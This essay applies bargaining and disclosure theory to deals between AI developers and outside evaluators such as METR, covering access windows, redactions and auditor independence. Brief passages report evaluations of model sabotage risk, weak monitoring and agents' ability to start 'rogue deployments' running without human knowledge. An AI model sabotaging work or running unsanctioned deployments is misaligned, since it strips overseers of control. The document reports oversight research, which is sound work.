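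In a simplified example, Ana is selling Ben a bicycle that is worth $100 to her. It is worth either $160 or $120 to Ben, only he knows which, and each week of delay reduces both their gains by 10 per cent. If Ana also knew his valuation, the price would be about $130 in the first case and $110 in the second. If the bicycle is worth $160 to Ben, he gains $30 by paying $130, but he would gain $50 if he could convince Ana that it is worth only $120 to him and pay $110.

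If a keen Ben must stay silent for almost five weeks to pass for a less keen buyer, the $50 he would gain is worth only $30 to him now, so he may as well pay $130 today. A less keen Ben would lose money at $130, so he waits and then offers $110. Ana believes him because a keen buyer would have had nothing to gain by waiting so long. Even bargainers who could reply within the hour may take weeks, because the silence has to last long enough to deter a keen buyer.

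A developer that takes weeks to answer an auditor may be signaling that it has little to gain from a deal. But the signal is convincing only if waiting would have hurt a developer with more to gain. When a release will go ahead on a fixed date whatever happens, a developer loses little by leaving emails unanswered, so the auditor can learn almost nothing from its silence about how much it would gain from a deal.

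### Worthwhile deals that fail

Delay wastes part of the gain from a deal, and private information can also keep the two sides from reaching one. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading" (1983) that, in many situations, no bargaining procedure can prevent this.

Suppose Ana and Ben each privately tell a mediator what the bicycle is worth to them, and the mediator orders a sale whenever Ben's figure is higher. Ben will understate his figure if that lowers the price, and Ana will overstate hers if that raises it. The mediator can keep Ben honest by charging him whatever Ana reported, so that his own report never affects what he pays, and can keep Ana honest by paying her whatever Ben reported. If the bicycle is worth $100 to Ana and $160 to Ben, Ben pays $100, Ana receives $160, and the mediator has to cover the $60 difference.

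Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no cleverer rule avoids a shortfall on average if the two sides take part voluntarily and neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. Without an outside subsidy, some good deals must fail. If both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best procedure produces a sale only when the gain is at least $25. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales don't happen, but these are the less valuable ones, so Ana and Ben lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gain.

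Audits that would leave both sides only slightly better off are the most likely to fall through. Outside money could help them go ahead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators who work inside developers, including with funding.

The theorem doesn't apply if both sides are certain to gain from some fixed set of terms, because they can adopt those terms without bluffing. This may be part of the appeal of a standard window like METR's 10 working days.

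### Posing as a side that never yields

Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, in "Bargaining and Reputation" (2000), study obstinate bargainers and their imitators, as Fanning does, but without a deadline.

Suppose the auditor and a hurried developer each demand 80 per cent of the disputed range, so the auditor wants a window of 17 days and the developer wants one of 8. Each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other is obstinate. A side that softens its demand reveals that it is not obstinate, and then has to give in. So both wait, and every week without a concession makes each look more likely to be obstinate.

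A reasonable bargainer keeps waiting only if the other side's chance of yielding makes up for what it loses by the delay. The developer, which loses 10 per cent a week, needs that chance to be about 3.5 per cent a week, while the auditor needs only 0.7 per cent. An auditor that was only pretending to be obstinate would therefore probably have yielded sooner than a developer doing the same, so the auditor's continued refusal is more convincing, and its reputation for obstinacy grows about five times as fast. Because the developer can foresee the outcome, in equilibrium it gives in immediately about 98 per cent of the time, and the window is 17 days.

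When obstinate bargainers are very rare and might hold to any of many different demands, the split approaches the one in Rubinstein's 1982 model, so the more patient side still gets the larger share. An impatient developer can overcome this disadvantage if the auditor already thinks it may be obstinate, but the auditor would have to put that chance above about 41 per cent before becoming the side that might give in at once.

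### When the audit changes what there is to divide

In all four models, bargaining reveals something about the bargainers but doesn't change what they are bargaining over. An audit is more like letting Ben ride the bicycle before he pays. If he finds a crack in the frame, the $60 gain may disappear.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a serious fault. If the developer releases a faulty model, there is a 50 per cent chance that the fault is discovered and costs the developer $300 million, so the expected loss is $150 million. If an auditor finds the fault first and tells only the developer, fixing it costs $40 million. Finding a fault is therefore worth $110 million to the developer, and an audit certain to find any fault is worth $11 million before subtracting the cost of the audit.

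If the auditor publishes what it finds, and the news costs the developer another $150 million in lost business, finding a fault leaves the developer $40 million worse off than risking release with the fault undetected. The audit's expected cost to the developer is then $4 million.

The developer's own test results affect how much each kind of audit is worth to it. If they have raised its estimate of the chance of a fault to 50 per cent, the confidential audit is worth $55 million to it and the published one costs it $20 million. A worried developer should therefore be the most eager to have a confidential audit and the most reluctant to have a public one. An auditor that sees a developer welcome deep access but resist the publication clause has some reason to wonder whether the developer has already found signs of a fault.

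The auditor's position also changes with the result. A serious finding makes publication more valuable to the auditor and the public. It may also end the developer's hurry, because the developer no longer wants to launch. The contract has to cover results that neither side could predict when they signed it.

Real findings can be more complicated than a pass or a fail. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of its models, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the report's evidence didn't establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Anthropic could hardly have predicted that result or whether it would help.

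### What a refusal reveals

When a developer turns an auditor away, outsiders can also draw conclusions from the refusal. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that outsiders should expect the worst.

Suppose developers' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an audit would prove a model's score. If nobody allowed an audit, customers would assume the average, 50. Every developer with a score above 50 would then want an audit. Customers would work out that the remaining scores average 25, so developers above 25 would want one too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from an audit, so customers would assume that a developer who refuses one has a score of 0.

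The argument holds only if audits are free and customers know that every developer could have had one. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure is costly, those with less favorable information withhold it. If an audit costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because its secrets might leak, developers with scores below 20 refuse. At 30 points, everyone below 60 refuses, and at 50 or more, everyone does. A refusal is then only weak evidence of danger, because many fairly safe developers refuse too.

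Developers with low scores can also hide among those that can't allow an audit. If one developer in five can't allow one for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a contract with a customer, then developers that can, but have scores below about 31, do better to stay silent and let customers assume they can't either.

Customers can't draw any conclusion from a refusal they don't know about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which each company could leave silently before approving the use of its confidential information. All four stayed, but if one had left, the public might never have known. The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considered this a real improvement on earlier deals.

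Companies could still redact their own non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. This candour helps readers, but it makes METR less convincing as a bargainer that never yields.

### METR inside Anthropic

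In October 2026, Anthropic gave a six-member METR team employee-like access, including company equipment, desks and internal tools at roughly the level of its own risk team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against human intentions. The fullest account of the terms is a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

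Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, and because these details seldom matter to a risk assessment but would do a lot of damage if they leaked. It can approve exceptions when they do matter. The six METR staff are also walled off from the rest of the organization.

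Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes about risk, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR can say publicly what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Agreeing on the redaction categories in advance makes a redaction less suspicious, because Anthropic chose what kinds of information to hide before anyone knew what the team would find. Letting Anthropic decide what falls into those categories brings back some of the suspicion.

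METR's best-known work at Anthropic began before these terms. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR also interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

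METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Estimates from test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. The team wasn't unanimous, and it based its judgement partly on evidence the public can't see.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's report, a broader right than the one it announced in October. METR could say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk. But METR wrote that, with most of its best evidence removed, readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

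Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should be reluctant to publish such information for safety reasons, and a company that wants to stay ahead should be reluctant for commercial reasons, so we can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more to Anthropic.

Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had made the case for publishing more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts that some redactions are unavoidable but argues that published evidence lets companies learn from each other's safety work, brings in scientists with different incentives, and lets outsiders judge the evaluators. The first benefit is hard to separate from Anthropic's worry, because a rival that can copy a safety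 method from a detailed report may also learn how to train models faster.

The November report is hard to read as evidence that Anthropic was hiding bad news. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic let METR publish that the company's progress had roughly doubled and that its public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors may have welcomed news of faster progress that alarmed people concerned about safety.

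The redactions in Anthropic's August report are more worrying. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the speedup might plausibly have passed 2. The public statement matched the estimate but left out the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

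METR's October review of another part of the August report went further. The private version included examples of worrying model behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After seeing them, the reviewers thought some risks of sabotage were higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested, and they recommended publishing four of the withheld items (春夏冬). Here, at least, the withheld evidence was unfavourable, as Grossman and Milgrom would have expected.

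### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's three arrangements in 2026 differ in what its staff could see and in what readers could learn about omissions:

| Arrangement | Depth of access | Developer's control over publication | What METR could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Strongest internal models, raw chain of thought and other private information | No approval of the report; could redact its own information or leave silently | METR mentioned only those highly relevant to its conclusions |
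| Study of Anthropic's research, August to October | Internal data, scores for unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information | That they existed, and whether findings depended on them |
| Employee-like access, from October | Internal tools and systems, with a few exclusions | No veto; could remove information in agreed categories | Whether METR thought them justified |

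Anthropic's current policy gives evaluators with deeper access more freedom to publish. It has three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what evaluators need for a narrow question and must approve what they publish. In the upper two, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. The pattern would be reversed if developers simply exchanged deeper access for more control over publication.

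Deeper access can improve an auditor's conclusions while leaving readers less able to check them. METR's agreement with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol involved this trade-off, as did SecureBio's review of the biological and chemical risks in Anthropic's February report. SecureBio received the unredacted report, 110 further pages and answers to more than 70 questions, while Anthropic kept the right to veto or redact the review.

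A developer could let a second reader check the evidence in confidence. In November, the House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted study. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In its reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off it continued to assess.

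The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons for withholding material from the public do not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. Confidential disclosure would largely meet the objection about rivals, as long as the committee could keep the material secret. Its members would probably also need technical help to judge the evidence, since METR's own researchers disagreed about what it meant.

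## What changes when there are several parties and the same ones meet again?

The British committee that wants METR's unredacted study had no part in Anthropic and METR's deal about publishing it. Rubinstein's model has only two parties, so it leaves out third parties like the committee. It also assumes the two sides will never negotiate again, but METR reviewed three new Anthropic models between September and November 2026 alone.

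### Three people and $60

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third person, Cara, can share $60 only if all three agree on the split. They take turns proposing splits, and each has a discount factor of 0.9. In *Bargaining and markets*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) report an example by Avner Shaked in which every division of the money is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium.

Suppose everyone expects Ana to propose a very unequal split, with $5 for herself, $5 for Ben and $50 for Cara. If she asks for $15 instead, only $45 is left for the other two, so at least one of them gets less than $30. Everyone then expects that person to refuse and to receive the whole $60 in the next round. That is worth $54 now, which is more than Ana offered, so the person refuses. Ana would end up with nothing, so she does better to propose the original split.

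The $60 reward has to be credible too. Suppose Ben makes the next proposal and the plan requires him to give everything to Cara. If he tries to keep even one dollar, he offers either Ana or Cara less than $30, and that person can refuse and expect the whole $60 a round later. Ben gets nothing either way, so every threat in the plan is credible.

The plan works if the discount factor is at least 1/2, meaning that getting everything in the next round is worth at least half of everything now. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, studies a version with n equally patient people, in which whoever refuses makes the next proposal. In that version the discount factor must be above 1/(n − 1), so the threshold falls to 1/3 with four people. With two people it would have to be above 1, which is impossible. Ana can offer her only opponent almost the whole pie now, and nobody would refuse that to get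 the whole pie later.

The weekly discount factors in the running example, 0.90 for the developer and 0.98 for the auditor, are far above 1/2. If a release needed the consent of a developer, an auditor and a government, any terms could therefore be consistent with the theory.

To get a single answer, we can assume that nobody's behaviour depends on earlier offers. In Ray's version, if three people each have a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer then gets about 36 per cent and the others get about 32 per cent each. The same method works when the parties are not equally patient. Suppose the government is as patient as the auditor, and the two must test one after the other. If the developer makes the first offer, it keeps only 1.4 of the 15 disputed days, and the auditor and the government get 6.8 each. Without the government, the auditor got 12.5 of those days, so adding the government takes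 far more days from the auditor than from the developer. But two testers can usually query a model at the same time, in which case they don't have to divide the days between them.

### When auditors compete

Shaked's result requires everyone's consent. Auditors competing for the same job are in a weaker position, because the developer needs only one of them.

Suppose a developer can't release without an audit and two identical auditors are available. If it asks both for their terms at once, each has a reason to offer a shorter window than the other, down to 5 days, the shortest either considers worthwhile. If it has to negotiate with one auditor at a time, the second may make no difference, because threatening to switch gains the developer nothing when the other auditor would hold out for the same 17.5 days. How the developer picks an auditor can therefore matter more than how many there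 are.

Real auditors aren't interchangeable. A developer worried about biological weapons can't replace SecureBio with Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities. But a developer that mainly wants to say that outsiders have tested its model can choose whichever auditor asks for the least.

Developers usually choose their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select, and proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned auditors to developers, auditors could no longer win work by offering easier terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats, which gives auditors another reason not to push for stricter terms.

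### AEF-1 as a shared minimum

Auditors could limit this competition by agreeing to refuse work that doesn't meet minimum terms. The closest thing they have to such an agreement is AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published in December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that works on AI oversight, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

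SecureBio, which helped develop the AEF-1 standard, describes how it applies the standard under five headings: sufficient access and resources, conflicts of interest, autonomy in analysis, transparent methods, and protection of sensitive information. It asks for a version of the model close to the one that will ship, and for another without safety filters. It never accepts payment that depends on its results. Developers see its report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they can't redact results to hide unfavourable findings.

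These terms are better than the veto SecureBio accepted when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. That was a review of a document, though, and SecureBio's principles cover model assessments.

If SecureBio considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report. So SecureBio uses AEF-1 more as a minimum for independence and honesty than for access. The standard's 20 working days isn't a firm limit either, since METR has used the AEF-1 checklist and has worked with windows half as long.

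A firm minimum of 20 days would probably leave many models without an audit. In the earlier example, where an unaudited release is worth 0.70 to the developer, the developer rejects any audit longer than 9.5 days. A common minimum stops auditors from undercutting one another, but it doesn't make an audit more valuable to the developer. It could still help indirectly if part of the 0.70 comes from being able to advertise another auditor's quick test, because a minimum that every auditor respects would remove that part.

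Suppose the auditors agree to refuse anything under 9 days. The developer picks at random among equal offers, but an auditor that offers 8 days is certain to get the job. The others then abandon the agreement, and windows fall to 5 days for good. If launches are eight weeks apart and the auditors lose 2 per cent a week by waiting, up to eight auditors can sustain the agreement. With more than eight, each auditor's chance of being picked is so small that it does better by breaking the agreement. If the others take three launches to notice, only three auditors can sustain it.

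AEF-1 could help by making undercutting visible. SecureBio, for example, now promises to publish the length of its access window. Non-profit auditors may be less tempted to undercut than the example assumes, because an auditor that mainly wants the model tested well loses little when another capable auditor does the work. But newcomers can ignore the agreement, and a joint refusal to work might raise questions under competition law.

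AEF-1 was two months old when Apollo Research declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 in the time it had. The British and American institutes tested the model anyway, so a common minimum clearly didn't govern that launch.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 is weak even on independence. Its employment question covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. METR could correctly answer "No" even though one evaluator in its study of Anthropic's research was discussing a job with Anthropic. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

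Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its own auditor but doesn't expressly bar a rival from controlling that auditor. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, an interpretability company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds.

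Gaps like these are fairly easy to close with a longer checklist. Bak-Coleman's objection that AEF-1 can't address future access is harder to answer, because an auditor can disclose every past job and investment and still worry that it won't get the next invitation if its report is unfavourable.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) went further. It asks companies to let in several evaluation organisations, leave them full editorial control, and allow them to say where they disagree with each other. Having several auditors inside at once would make it harder for a company to drop a critical one quietly. The conditions are only requests, however, and auditors would still have to decide what to do when a company meets only some of them.

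### Rival developers and rival governments

Competition can lead developers to accept shorter testing windows than they would choose together. In the earlier example where testing delays the launch, a developer that loses 10 per cent a week by waiting accepts at most 10.6 days of testing, while one that loses 5 per cent accepts the full 20.

Suppose a developer that waits loses 10 per cent when rivals launch quickly and 5 per cent when they wait too. Each developer is then willing to allow auditors 20 days if all the others do, but not much more than 10 if the others allow only 10. The companies could settle into either pattern, and a joint promise might move them from short audit windows to long ones.

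Something like this happened in September 2026. As Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts, the leaders of several frontier companies called for pacing AI development, and companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. A joint promise depends on each company being able to see that the others are keeping it.

Governments can also obstruct each other. In September, the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute before release. By 11 October it had reversed that request, according to a newspaper report that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

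The American government could stop an agreement between a developer and the British institute without being a party to it, by making the developer worse off if it agreed. American officials probably wanted to see the models first or to control who learned about the models' weaknesses. The two governments weren't competing for something scarce, since both can test the same model on the same days.

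The reversal is harder to explain by bargaining power, because Britain still couldn't block a release. Reuters gives no reason for it. American officials may have wanted the British results, or developers may have objected to losing a useful tester. Shaked's game doesn't explain the reversal either, because a theory that allows every outcome would have fitted the September request and the October reversal equally well. The reversal only allows developers to share their models, so the institute again depends on their consent.

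### The public has no seat

Everyone who uses or is harmed by a model has an interest in how well auditors test it, but most of them don't take part in the negotiations. A deal can therefore be the best possible for the developer and the auditor but poor for everyone else.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a related choice, in which a developer decides how many weeks to give software defenders a new model before attackers can use it too. Defenders need the head start because they must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, while attackers only need a working exploit. The developer counts the full benefit to defenders and subtracts a fixed amount for each week of waiting. It chooses a shorter head start when that amount is larger.

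Landolt and colleagues fitted the game to Anthropic's step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. When the game included two software flaws, the developer's best choice was 24 weeks of early access, which cut attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. The direction of the result is more reliable than the number of weeks, because the cost of delay can't be measured from public data and the estimates of what each model can do came from five AI personas, all running on GPT-5.1.

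Landolt and colleagues note in their discussion that the chosen window can be shorter than is best for society, because the developer considers its private cost of delay. They don't derive this, but an example for audits shows how it can happen. Suppose the first week of testing would prevent $50 million of expected harm, and the next four weeks would prevent $40, $30, $20 and $10 million. Each week costs the developer $35 million, of which $25 million is business that moves to a rival. A developer that gives the harm full weight stops after two weeks. For society, the rival's gain offsets the $25 million, leaving a cost of $10 million a week. Even if users lose another $5 million a week by waiting for the model, the total is $15 million, so four weeks would be best. A developer that would bear only a fifth of the harm wouldn't test at all.

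If the model were speeding up medical research, for example, users could lose far more than $5 million a week, and a shorter window might be better for society. The bargaining doesn't account for that loss either. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers for future work, although competition is probably a large part of why delay is expensive.

An auditor can represent the public to some extent, particularly if it is funded by donations. But it bargains for what it values itself, such as interesting access and a good report, and the public can't easily tell when the auditor has conceded too much.

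### Dealing with the same company again

If the same two sides expect to meet at every launch, each can base its behaviour on what the other did before. By a result in game theory called the folk theorem, players who care enough about the future can then sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone.

This is bad for an auditor facing a developer that can release without an audit. In the running example, repetition can easily lower the average window, but it can't raise it above 9.5 days, because the developer can always go without an audit. Suppose both sides have come to expect 6 days, and the developer launches unaudited whenever an auditor asks for more. If the developer ever gave in, later auditors would ask for 9.5 days. Refusing lowers the developer's payoff by at most 0.233 on this launch and raises it by 0.233 on every later one, so the developer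 does better by refusing if the next launch matters to it at least half as much as this one.

If the developer can't release without a deal, parties who bargain repeatedly can sustain any access window from 5 to 20 days. METR's two windows of 10 working days each could reflect a custom of this kind, but so could almost any other pair of identical windows.

Repetition doesn't always have this effect. In Busch and Wen's model, where both sides keep making choices that affect each other while they disagree, some negotiations still have a single equilibrium with immediate agreement. Repeated dealings can also make the surplus larger, because a developer can trust an auditor with its secrets if a leak would end all future access. Trust is especially useful in long assessments because, as Charnock and colleagues observe, it is hard to anticipate every kind of access an evaluator will need.

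The same dependence can make an auditor less candid. Suppose that publishing an unwelcome finding is worth 10 points to an auditor, each later audit of that developer is worth 3, and each audit counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. All the later audits together are then worth 27 points. The auditor will publish only if it thinks the chance of losing access as a result is below 37 per cent.

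Developers have some reason not to use this threat, since an auditor known for staying silent can't reassure anybody. An auditor with several clients also loses less if one of them drops it. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta. That protection disappears if the other companies also avoid an auditor that one has dropped.

Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators to reduce familiarity and the risk of capture. Rotation may make individual evaluators less attached to the developer, but their organisation would still depend on the developer for future access. Guaranteeing an auditor access to several future models, whatever it concludes about the current one, would address that dependence more directly.

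### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report involved several parties that may meet again. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust.

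METR wrote a private report for each company before it wrote the public one. A week before publication, it sent the companies a draft of the public report to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response.

Working with four companies at once probably helped METR keep the final word. If one company had left, METR could still have published a report about the others, whereas an ordinary audit covers a single company and ends if that company withdraws.

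By contrast, the companies' right to leave silently weakened METR's position. It gave each of them an outside option that would do almost no harm to its reputation, so METR had to keep the terms acceptable to all four until they had approved the use of their information. In the earlier example, the prospect of bad publicity lengthened the window by three days. METR gave up that kind of pressure, presumably because some companies might not have joined without the right to leave silently.

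METR says its need for strong working relationships influenced its decision to offer the silent exit. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Each choice is reasonable on its own. For example, a comparison could hurt whichever company had disclosed the most. But comparisons might also have pushed the companies to compete on safety, and a reader can't tell how much METR would still have left out if it had never needed to work with these companies again. METR was already tentatively planning a similar exercise for late 2026.

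### Assessments without a launch date

METR designed the pilot to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of individual models before release. Because these assessments aren't tied to a launch date, the developer loses its main reason to keep testing short.

It also removes the developer's hurry. Suppose each week of delay now reduces the value of a deal by only 1 per cent for the developer, mostly because of staff time, and still by 2 per cent for the auditor, because the auditor's information goes out of date. If the developer makes the first offer, it gets 67 per cent of the disputed range, compared with 17 per cent when it was rushing to launch. If that range is 5 to 20 days, the access window would be 9.9 days.

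But the range itself should grow, because testing that doesn't hold up a product is much less of a burden on the developer, which might then accept up to 60 days. The auditor's third of that larger range gives it a window of about 23 days. The pilot lasted four weeks, about twice as long as METR's later windows before releases. That fits this explanation better than the idea that METR had become a stronger bargainer.

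Much of the bargaining is then about what the report can disclose rather than how many days of access the auditor gets. METR still had a planned publication date, and before then it needed each company's approval to include non-public facts. A company can keep a fact out of the report by refusing or by answering slowly, so the auditor is again the one under time pressure, as it is when a release will go ahead regardless.

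Auditors without blocking power give up little by separating their work from launches, because they could rarely delay one. A government that can block a release would give up its strongest source of leverage. The separation also has a downside for the public, because a company can finish one assessment in March and release a much stronger model in April that no outsider has tested.

Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A developer could give the findings more influence by promising not to release a substantially stronger model until it has responded to the latest assessment. The launch would then be part of the bargaining again, and the developer would again be the side that loses by waiting.
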